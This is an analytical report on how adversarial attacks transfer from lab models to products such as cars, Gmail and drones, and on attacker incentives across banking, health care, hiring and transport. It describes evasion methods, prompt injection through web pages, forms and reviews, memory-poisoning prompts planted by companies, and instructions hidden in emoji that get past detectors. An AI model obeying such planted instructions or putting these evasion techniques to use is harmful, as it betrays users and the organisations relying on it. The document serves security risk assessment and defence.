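Attacks made for one steering model have usually failed on others, even though driving should be an easy case for an attacker because a camera image consists of pixels. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested three models that output a steering angle, scaled from −1 to 1, instead of choosing from a list of labels. An attack succeeded if it changed the angle by more than 0.3. With full access to the model, four of the five methods succeeded about 98% of the time on average. When the researchers reused attacks on a different model, the average success rate was about 4%, ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

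They suggest that steering models may fit the same data in more varied ways than classifiers do, but they did not test this. Their measure of success offers another explanation. A classifier's label can flip after a small push if the image is already near a boundary, while a steering attack that loses half its effect may fall below 0.3 and count as a failure. The results for the three attacks that the researchers reused fit this explanation:

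| Attack | Change in angle on one sample image, with full access | Average success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| One optimised pattern for all images | 0.72 | 8.7% |
| One generated pattern for all images | 0.51 | 3.7% |
| A generated pattern for each image | 0.41 | 0.7% |

The attacks with the largest effect on the original model also carried over best. But the steering angles come from a single image, so this is only weak evidence. A change in angle too small to count as a successful attack here could still make a car drift out of its lane.

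Newer studies also find little transfer. *UniAda* (2026) reports that three attacks all carried over weakly from one driving model to another. *Off the Rails* (2026) made a fixed pattern for each of four models that plan a car's route and tried it on the other three. The patterns had almost no effect on models from different design families and worked only partly within the one family that had several members.

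Changing every pixel of an image is also less realistic on the road than in a laboratory. Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker has already put malware in the car that can alter each camera image before it reaches the model. An attacker without that access has to change something in the camera's view, such as a sign.

### When the input is free text

Language models could remove much of the protection that strict forms provide, because the models accept free text in every sector. Suppose the bank adds a sixth field to its loan application, asking why applicants need the money, and has a language model read the form. An applicant could then write an instruction or a false story directly into the model's input, as job applicants already can in their CVs.

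How much protection the bank loses depends on what it lets the language model decide. If the model approves loans, one sentence in the sixth field could outweigh the other five, and checking payslips would no longer be enough. If the model only copies the five fields into the old scoring system, the bank can verify them as before, and a false income of €2,800 will still fail that check. If the model writes a summary for a loan officer, the planted text could mislead the officer even though the score stays the same.

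Free text has constraints too. Positive Security's testers had to fit their attack into payment references of 140 characters, and a person who reads an application may notice a strange instruction. Attackers can try to avoid detection by making changes that people can't see. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks on trading systems that hide words in a news headline or replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, so that the system misses good news about a company. These changes take almost no effort to make, but simple cleaning rules can remove many of them.

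However, cleaning rules don't catch everything. The survey also reports that Hackett and colleagues hid instructions in the computer codes behind emoji and got past detectors every time on two datasets, while language models could still read the instructions. No cleaning rule can remove an ordinary sentence that is false. A bank that replaces a form with a chatbot could therefore allow an attack that the form had prevented, even if the new system makes fewer mistakes with honest applicants.

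## Attacks on models compared with attacks on finished products

Most of the success rates so far come from tests on a model by itself or on an agent in a simulated workplace. A product surrounds its model with other software, and sometimes with more sensors and people who check the output. Any of these may stop an attack, so the fourth premise for carrying one over is that it gets past them. Researchers rarely test products that people can buy, and much of the evidence from such tests comes from driving.

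### Published attacks on four cars

Many cars have a sign reader, which finds traffic signs in the camera image and passes them to the dashboard or the driver-assistance software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks from earlier papers on the sign readers of four car models on sale.

Not every car reads every kind of sign, so the researchers counted *functions*, such as one car's reading of stop signs. The four cars gave them five functions. They tried three attacks on each function, and made each attack with two different surrogate models:

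5 functions × 3 attacks × 2 surrogates = 30 combinations.

Each combination was run three times. Twenty-eight of the 30 had no effect, for a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. The other two succeeded every time, and both were attacks on the same car's reading of stop signs.

The sample is small, and how small depends on what one treats as a separate observation:

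| What counts as one observation | Successes | True rates that fit the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A combination | 2 of 30 | 0.8–22% |
| A function | 1 of 5 | 0.5–72% |
| A run of a successful combination | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| A run of a failed combination | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |

If the 30 combinations were independent, a true success rate of 51.6% would produce two or fewer successes in only about one in five million studies. But each function appears in six combinations, and a car that resists one attack may well resist the others for the same reason. If the outcome depended only on the function, the study would effectively have five observations, and a true rate of 51.6% would produce at most one success about 17% of the time. The results are good evidence that an attack with a high published rate may do nothing to a particular car, but much weaker evidence about how many cars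 would resist.

### What a memory for signs does

The researchers propose that the cars' memory caused many of the failures. Some sign readers keep a record of each sign they detect and its location, even if the camera then stops picking up the sign.

Suppose that a car gets *n* independent chances to read a sign as it approaches, and that an attack works at each of them with probability *p*. To hide a real sign from a car that remembers, the attack has to work every time, because a single correct reading is enough for the car. The chance of that is

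*pⁿ*.

An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success. The chance of at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

With ten chances, the two attacks have very different prospects:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

Ningfei Wang, one of the researchers, said in a statement from UC Irvine (2025) that the product's memory feature makes it harder to hide a sign but makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

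The formulas also make some older results look less dangerous. The improved stickers hid a stop sign in 63.5% of outdoor video frames. At that rate, a car that remembers signs it has detected, and has ten independent chances to detect this one, would miss it only about 1% of the time.

Neighbouring frames of a video look much alike, however, so the chances are not independent. If ten frames are equivalent to only three independent ones, an attack with a 50% chance of working on each frame hides a sign 12.5% of the time and fakes one 87.5% of the time. If the attack succeeds or fails on all ten frames together, both figures are 50% and memory makes no difference.

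Memory alone also doesn't explain every result. One car showed no evidence of having a memory and still resisted the attacks, perhaps because the attacks didn't carry over from the surrogates to its model. The one car the attacks fooled did have a memory. This is consistent with the formula, because an attack that works at nearly every moment can still hide a sign from a car with memory.

A carmaker could try to stop fake signs by making the car react only after several sightings. Suppose the car must see a sign at eight of ten moments. A fake sign that works half the time would then succeed only 5.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% if one sighting were enough. But an attacker who hides a real sign half the time would succeed 94.5% of the time. The carmaker has to decide which mistake is worse, and a rule that suits stop signs might be wrong for speed limits.

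### Attacks that did fool cars

Five years earlier, a team at Harman, which makes electronics for cars, had much more success against a car's sign reader. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), they altered speed limit signs with grey marks that could pass for wear, so that a model would misread them. They had no access to the car's model and expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work.

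They therefore filtered the signs before printing any. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and ran the photos through a second model of their own. About 100 candidates fooled that model from more than 90% of the usable angles. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test track at 30–70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap.

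The 40% applies only to signs that had survived the filter, and nobody knows how many of the original 1,500 would have worked. When the car did not react to a sign at all, Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure, whereas a study of hiding attacks would have counted a success. Some signs made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, and the team counted these as successes.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, later tested an attack that fakes signs, the kind of attack that a car's memory helps. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like posters or graffiti to people but that a sign-recognition system classifies as a particular sign. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory.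 The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing in 97% of the runs.

Another reason published attacks fail on cars may be that they often don't work on models other than the one they were made for. One of the older attacks that Ma and colleagues used for comparison fooled its target model 98.6% of the time, but seven other models only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time. An attack like that would probably fail on a car with an unfamiliar model, whether or not the car had a memory. The new pictures worked on all eight models, at rates from 42% to 100%.

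An experimenter watched the dashboard in the car tests, so the 97% measures what the cars displayed, not how they drove. The researchers tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Two older attacks, one of them tested in two versions, never made it stop. The simulated car recognised the fake sign from much further away than it recognised one of the older attacks. In a separate outdoor test on a detector, the fake sign worked from as far as 30 metres and that older attack only from about 15. An attack that works only at close range can fool the model but leave the car too little time to act on the mistake.

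### Commercial image services

A commercial image recognition service is little more than a model that customers use over the internet. Unlike a car, it has no memory for signs and no braking system, so tests on such services show how much less effective attacks are just because the attacker doesn't know the model.

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four of them. They built surrogates of several designs, trained them in different ways and used nine attack methods, which made 180 settings. With 200 photographs in each setting, they had 36,000 altered images for each of two tasks. In the task of recognising objects, the average results for the most common family of surrogates were:

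| Service | Correct answer missing | Attacker's answer present |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The second column can exceed the first because these services return several labels for one picture. A service can list both the correct object and the one the surrogate named. The customer's own software then chooses which label to use, so whether the attack does harm can depend on code that the service's supplier never sees.

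The table doesn't rank the services reliably. Mao and colleagues matched the services' labels to their own by hand and used only ten kinds of object. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS but 10% for the other two. They also counted every altered image that lacked the correct label, including any the service would have got wrong without the alteration.

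The averages are for an attacker who chooses a setting at random, and a better-informed attacker would succeed more often. A simple method that changes the image in one step removed the correct answer about 21% of the time across the four services, compared with 14% for all methods together. Laboratory research had already found that one-step methods carry over better than methods that repeat many small steps, and the same was true on commercial services.

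Other laboratory findings did not hold on the commercial services. In earlier work, attacks made with surrogates of one popular design, VGG, had carried over best, but no design was best here. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler models often make better surrogates. On the commercial services, the simplest surrogate was not consistently the best, and one of medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones. However, Mao and colleagues measured simplicity by counting layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues measured it by how much the loss varies between training samples. An attacker who picks a shallow network because of the earlier result may gain nothing.

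### A malware detector in Gmail

Google's Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. A quick check first looks for known malware. Software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs. One of the programs that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has published.

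In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a team from Google and Google DeepMind attacked Magika, the network that identifies each file's type so it can be sent to the right scanner, instead of the scanners themselves. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the file goes to a scanner that isn't looking for malicious PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the specialised PDF scanner, which would be harder.

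The attack changes bytes that the file can work without. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Gmail used the same version that Google had published, so the researchers could compute the changes with full access to the model. By changing 13 bytes, they fooled Magika 90% of the time.

To get a malicious file through Gmail, the researchers also had to work around other parts of the product. Gmail blocked some files based on their extensions, and appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it, so the researchers removed the extension. They also started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, and changed it further to get past older software for identifying file types. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled. A recipient's computer might be unable to open a file without an extension, but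 the PDF opened normally on one version of Linux.

The 90% figure therefore applies to one model inside the product. The study includes a single demonstration against the whole product, as did Blue41's test of a bank's assistant, and the share of malicious files that would get through is unknown.

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that would let Google keep publishing Magika. Using a privately retrained copy in Gmail was not enough, because an attacker with one surrogate model still succeeded 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes, and could do better by training more surrogates. Training the model on attacked files helped against small changes, but once the training covered changes of 15 bytes, accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to below 90%.

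One defence uses a secret key and one round of a standard encryption method to scramble the bytes before the model reads them. A surrogate model trained with a different key learns different patterns, so attacks developed on it carry over poorly to the defended model.

| Attacker | Bytes changed | Magika fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Has Gmail's model, ignores whether the file still works | 5 | 90% |
| Has Gmail's model, keeps the file working | 13 | 90% |
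| Has one surrogate for a privately retrained model | 10 | 35% |
| Has 512 surrogates for a model with a secret key | 50 | 20% |

Google put the new version into Gmail. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. It does not protect against an attacker who obtains the key or searches for a weakness by sending Gmail many files. Malware authors can also change more than 50 bytes, since the file doesn't have to convince a person. Even random changes make the model misclassify the file if there are enough of them.

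In the car tests, other parts of the product could make up for a mistake by the model. In Gmail, later stages relied on the model's answer, so one small mistake could make a working scanner ineffective. A hospital that uses one model to choose which specialist model reads a scan relies on the first model in the same way, and should test it at least as carefully as the specialist models.

### Drones, scale models and scans

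Transfer rates between models may not predict how well an attack works on finished products. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on consumer drones that follow a person by camera. A printed pattern makes the drone come too close, so that the attacker can catch it or make it crash. The best pattern carried over between models only 18.2% of the time, yet it deceived all three drones that the researchers bought. Perhaps these products did little to correct their models' mistakes, or their models happened to be easy targets, but three drones are too few to tell.

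There seems to be no 2026 equivalent of the four-car study for vehicles on sale or for medical devices in use. Recent driving research has used smaller or simulated vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car, and it succeeded 66–73% of the time against three families of image model. The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked* describes CHAI, a form of prompt injection that uses signs with written instructions against vehicles whose AI can read. It worked in 81.8% of simulated driving tests. In a hallway test, a small robotic vehicle followed a sign telling it to proceed even though its own output mentioned a possible collision. That vehicle was a research robot, however, and a commercial car might have a separate braking system that ignores the language model's output.

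Software separate from the model can keep an attack on the model from affecting the finished product. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect the vehicle when the tests included tracking, planning and control.

Medical research is further from testing finished products. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) suggests that realistic changes to an X-ray could hide a disease or cause a false alarm, but leaves open whether they would carry over to independently trained models, other hospitals or other scanners. Success rates on the model also don't account for checks that a hospital's product might include, such as comparing a new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones or showing it to a radiologist before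 anyone acts on it.

### Product features in other sectors

Other sectors have features that work like those in cars. Suppose a bank blocks a card after the first payment that looks suspicious. The block is a kind of memory. A thief whose payments each have a 90% chance of looking normal has only a 35% chance of making ten without being blocked. But someone who wants to get another customer's card blocked needs only one payment to look suspicious. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. The feature makes theft harder but also makes it easier to get another customer's card blocked, which a test that tried only theft would miss.

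A second sensor or a second model has similar effects. Suppose an attack makes a car's camera report a fake obstacle 50% of the time and its radar 10% of the time, independently. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it brakes for the fake one 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it does so 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% of the time. The second sensor protects against fake obstacles only under the first rule, but that rule also makes real obstacles easier to hide.

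The second check also has to be able to give a different result when the first is fooled. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black and white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Attackers can therefore target camera-based depth estimates too, and one printed object might fool both the software that recognises obstacles and the software that judges their distance. A bank that uses two similar language models to check the same application may have the same problem.

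Human review helps only with the cases that reach a person. If a hospital's model puts urgent scans first but a radiologist reads them all, an attack that hides a tumour from the model delays the diagnosis. If the radiologist sees only the scans that the model flags, the tumour may go unnoticed. People can miss altered images too, so *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested human readers as well as a diagnosis model. A reader who spots altered images in a study might still not overrule the product on a busy day, and checking this would require a test in the clinic.

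Limits on what a product can do don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. A car that can only display speed limits cannot brake in response to a fake sign. A claims assistant that can pay at most €200 without approval may be just as easy to fool as one without a limit, but each successful attack costs the insurer less.

| Feature | Attack it makes harder | Attack it can make easier | Evidence |
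|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Hiding something the product sees repeatedly | Faking something once | Present in cars on sale; the size of its effect comes from a formula |
| Tracking and planning | Causing a brief mistake | Hiding something, if the product needs several sightings | Tests with complete driving software |
| Second sensor or model | Fooling only one of them | Causing a false alarm, if either can trigger one | Attacks on depth estimates; no measured effect on a car on sale |
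| Fixed rules, such as checks on file names | Anything the rules cover | Anything the rules exempt from a stricter check | One demonstration in Gmail |
| Human review | Mistakes that a person sees and recognises | Mistakes in cases that staff assume the model has handled | Tests with human readers, not in everyday clinical work |
| Limits on action | Causing expensive harm | Usually none | Mostly follows from the design |

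None of these studies switched off a single feature and repeated the attack, which would be the proper way to measure that feature's effect. Outsiders can't easily do this to a car they have bought, but manufacturers could, and so could a bank with a test copy of its own system.

### Attackers who study the product

An attacker who knows how a product works can choose an attack that its features don't block. If a car remembers signs, the attacker can make a fake sign instead of hiding a real one, as Ma and colleagues did. If a mail service relies on file extensions, the attacker can remove the extension. The 6.67% from the four-car study therefore applies to attackers who use published methods unchanged, and it would poorly predict the results of a patient attacker who has a printer and one of those cars.

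Studying a product is much easier in some sectors than in others. Anyone with the money can buy a car or a drone and test it in private for months, and anyone can open a Gmail account. Few outsiders can run a hospital's triage system or a bank's fraud model, and every test they make on the live system may leave a record. Attackers can sometimes develop an attack without the product, though. The Harman team chose its signs using only its own models and a television, then tested them against the car.

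Defenders can also study their products, and some can respond to attacks faster than others. Google changed the model behind Gmail for all its users, while a car's sign reader may go years with few updates. A hospital whose supplier updates its software once a year should probably give less weight to an attack's failure today than a bank that can change its assistant within days. In either case, a test that only replays published attacks will tend to make the product look safer than it is. Testers should also know about the product's memory, rules and blind spots, and be free to design an attack around them.

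## Who attacks, and what a successful attack costs

A bank and a hospital can have the same weakness, yet attackers may target only the bank. The fifth premise for carrying an attack over is that someone gains by it. In the simplest model, an attacker tries only if

*p × G > C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what a success is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of an attempt, including the risk of punishment.

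Suppose a planted instruction works one time in 50 on both a bank's assistant and a hospital's. A success at the bank is worth €500 to a thief, so an attempt brings in €10 on average. The hospital's assistant only books appointments, and jumping the queue is worth €20 to a patient, or €0.40 per attempt. If an attempt costs €1, only the bank is worth attacking, but if the cost falls to €0.10, the hospital is too, even though its assistant hasn't changed.

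### Attackers prefer cheap methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and have little need for the calculations in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples.

That is weak evidence, because a victim may never notice a successful evasion. It also depends on the definition, since NIST's would include the earlier attempts to fool ID.me with masks.

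The case studies are more convincing. One is the commercial phishing detector that attackers confused with cropped and blurred images. Most of the pages it couldn't classify confidently in July 2022 were unlike its training data, and the tricks Apruzzese and colleagues found in a sample of the rest were decades old. Another is Facebook's spam detection, whose early layers block people who send many test messages. Few messages reach the deep learning model, and the verdict is delayed, so an attacker learns little from each attempt.

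The researchers also looked at a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 but was the first to submit. By number of queries, the usual measure, the winners were almost twice as efficient, but a criminal who values time might prefer the third-place team's approach. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none included people's time.

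An attacker can be effective without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that somebody attacking Gmail's file-type model could make random changes and keep the best ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still cited them to say there was no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

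### What outsiders can reach

Cheap methods also suit attackers because attackers often have little access to the systems they target. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems at work. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full knowledge of the model, while 34.6% described one where black-box evasion was possible.

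The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send, which the researchers compared with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Practitioners whose system allows this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100–1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000–100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
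| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

*The other 19.1% of practitioners did not answer.*

Few systems set their query limit at exactly the number that most attacks in the research need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, which covers about 24% of the practitioners, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

Research on poisoning has a similar problem. Most of the papers that Grosse and colleagues compared assume the attacker can alter 10–30% of the training data, but 71.6% of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to theirs. Nearly half adapted models made by someone else, though, so an attacker might reach their systems through the supplier.

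The survey cannot show whether banks are more exposed than hospitals. Only 13 participants worked in finance and insurance, compared with about 42 in health care and 25 in the car industry, and the published access figures combine all industries. The survey also dates from mid-2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

### When an attack needs only a sentence

Prompt injection takes less effort because the attacker needs no surrogate model, no queries and no knowledge of the target model. Anyone who can write a web page can try it. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates.

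Many of the people who wrote these instructions were hardly attackers in the usual sense. Roughly 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. In the web crawl, which supplied most of the cases, site operators had planted four out of five of the instructions on their own sites.

These instructions rarely work. In 5,200 trials, the 13 models tested obeyed them at most 8% of the time, and only 0.2–1.1% of the time when they received the page with its structure intact. However, the search looked for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so it would have missed an injection written to resemble ordinary payment data, like the one at bunq.

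Google's security staff reached similar conclusions from their own scan of the web. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes them as finding mostly individual site owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. A summary on daily.dev adds that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and that Google expects more attacks as automation makes them cheaper. The scan left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Because it covered public pages, it also missed private email, where a thief would be more likely to try an attack.

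Some attackers want money. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses whose page contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Other pages tried to make AI agents send payments. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an AI advertisement reviewer in use, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks.

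The claim that attackers use simple tactics has therefore held up well. The survey's figures on access, 4.1% and 34.6%, are less useful for judging the current risk, because they cover attackers who need to see a model or its answers. Someone who plants an instruction only needs the model to read it.

### Recommendation poisoning

The clearest case of one method spreading across industries involves marketing departments. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries in links sent by email during a 60-day period. The prompts tried to influence what AI assistants remember.

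The companies had put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, its advice may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor asks about an investment or a health problem.

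The attackers came from 14 industries, but their targets were a handful of assistants that people in every industry use, including Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. The finding therefore shows that businesses as different as health services, law firms and recipe sites had the same motive and could use the same method by changing little more than the name, not that 14 kinds of AI system share a weakness.

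Low cost probably explains much of the spread. Free software adds the button to a website, and its makers advertise it as a way to get cited by AI. The companies were all real businesses that put their own names in the prompts, so they evidently didn't fear punishment much. Even a tiny benefit per click could make the attempt worthwhile.

Microsoft did not publish a success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred when Microsoft tested it.

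### The Binance theft

At the other extreme, attackers spent months on one target. On 29 October 2026 they stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) gives the exchange's account:

| Date | What happened |
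|---|---|
| June | A developer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. |
| September | Another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code during a fake interview. |
| 20 October | The attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. |
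| 29 October | They used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft. |

Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element in the Binance hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, were familiar, and Segal said "none of it required a model".

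The case's relevance to attacks on AI depends on what the tool did. Binance's report did not specify what the tool was or how the attackers used it, according to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. The attackers may have fooled a model with planted instructions, or they may have simply used the access the tool already had, as the thieves did with Salesloft Drift. A hospital with an internal AI tool would need better resistance to prompt injection to prevent the first kind of attack and tighter permissions to limit the second.

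The amount at stake explains the thieves' patience, since even a 1% chance of stealing $6.3 billion is worth $63 million, enough to pay for many fake interviews. The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used* puts the affected assets at about $6.34 billion, of which about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by early November. Binance says it will bear the remaining loss of about $3.5 billion itself.

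### Why incident counts mislead

Counting entries in an incident database may not show which sector attackers prefer, because the entries depend on what journalists write and how the database processes it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports. Its entry on recommendation poisoning, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, attributes the practice to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had counted 31 companies and about 50 prompts. The entry tags only two of the 14 industries, health care and finance. A count by industry would therefore include the incident under both sectors, even though the companies came from many industries and the targets were general-purpose assistants.

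The same monitor includes the entry *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), which is about models that worked as intended. Counting every finance entry as an attack would wrongly include it.

Headlines can also assign the wrong cause. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) blames the theft on the developer who wanted an AI coding tool in June. The download showed the thieves whom to target, but they got in through the job interview three months later.

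Lists compiled by security specialists have a different bias, because a sector that researchers like to test will look dangerous in them. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Academics had carried out some of these attacks without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

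Many attacks never become public. Segal notes that an employee who falls for a fake interview can't report it without admitting to job hunting. Different reporting rates can reverse a ranking of sectors by number of attacks. If banks suffer 300 attacks and report 10% of them, while hospitals suffer 100 and report half, the database will contain 30 attacks on banks and 50 on hospitals.

### Motives in four sectors

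In health care, the most likely attackers may already work inside the system. Bortsova and colleagues, drawing on work by Finlayson and colleagues, describe how a clinic paid per treatment could alter a scan so that an insurer's model approves an unnecessary procedure. A drug company could alter images from a trial to make its product look effective. Neither would have to break in, because both already handle the images.

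Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.19% of health spending worldwide is lost to fraud and error, or $455 billion a year at 2013 levels. That figure includes honest mistakes, and it measures ordinary fraud, not attacks on AI. A dishonest clinic can already enter a false diagnosis code, which is easier than altering a scan. Altering scans would make sense mainly if insurers became good at catching false codes, or if altered scans were harder to detect, as Bortsova and colleagues think they could be.

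Every sector has simpler methods that compete with an attack on the model:

| Sector | Who might gain | A simpler way to do it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | A clinic that bills for unnecessary treatment | Enter a false diagnosis code | Insurers and patients |
| Finance | A thief | Trick an employee or customer | The firm or its customers |
| Hiring | An applicant | Lie openly on the CV | The employer and better applicants |
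| Road transport | Someone who wants to cause harm | Remove or cover the sign | Passengers and other road users |

Finance offers the most direct reward, because a successful attacker may get money. In hiring, each success is worth much less to the attacker, but adding hidden text to a CV takes almost no effort. About 1% of the CVs in the hireEZ study contained hidden text.

Attacks on road transport have the worst possible outcome, but attackers have the weakest motive to carry them out. Fooling a stranger's car normally earns the attacker nothing, and covering a stop sign affects human drivers as well as computers. The motive could grow if criminals found a way to profit, for instance by stopping delivery vehicles to rob them. A fake stop sign would work better for this than hiding a real one, and cars that store detected signs in memory are particularly vulnerable to fakes.

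### One injection, several victims

The organisation that runs an AI system is often not the one that pays for a successful attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built a test called StakeBench to measure this in online shopping. Two web agents, each with two different models, did errands on a copy of a shop while an attacker planted text in reviews, ratings and product descriptions. The researchers recorded whether the attack succeeded and, separately, whether it disrupted the user's errand. Averaged over the two agents, the indirect attacks had these results:

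| Party that the attack harms | Attack succeeded | User's errand disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50% | 19% |
| Seller | 58% | 37% |
| Platform | 47% | 35% |

The success rates are fairly close, but attacks on users disrupted the agent's task only about half as often as other attacks did. A user whose agent buys the wrong brand of coffee still gets coffee and may never complain. The seller who lost the sale can't tell that an injection caused it. If the shop checks only whether customers received an order, it will miss both losses.

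Wang and colleagues labelled every indirect attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too, so harm to the platform is partly a matter of definition. They measured how often attacks worked, not how much harm they did, so a leaked address and an unwanted purchase each count as one success.

In another of their tests, attacks promoting a product of the kind the user wanted worked 71% of the time on one agent and 79% on the other. For a product from a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. This suggests that a competing seller is well placed to attack, because the purchase that would benefit the seller is also one the agent is more likely to make.

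### Equal success rates, unequal losses

An organisation's expected loss per year is the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the loss from each success. In this invented example, attacks succeed 5% of the time everywhere:

| Organisation | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 1,000 | 50 | €300 | €15,000 |
| Bank | 200 | 10 | €4,000 | €40,000 |
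| Car fleet | 0.2 | 0.01 | €5 million | €50,000 |
| Hospital | 2 | 0.1 | €1 million | €100,000 |

The hospital's expected loss is almost seven times the recruiter's. But the hospital will lose nothing in about nine years out of ten, so its managers can learn very little from a year without losses. The recruiter's €300 includes the cost of a wasted interview but not the cost of missing a better applicant who wasn't interviewed.

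The table's order depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is the hardest figure to find out. If the hospital faced one attempt every five years instead of two a year, its expected loss would fall from €100,000 to €10,000, the lowest in the table. More testing might show that the true success rate is 4% or 6%, but that would change the €100,000 only to €80,000 or €120,000.

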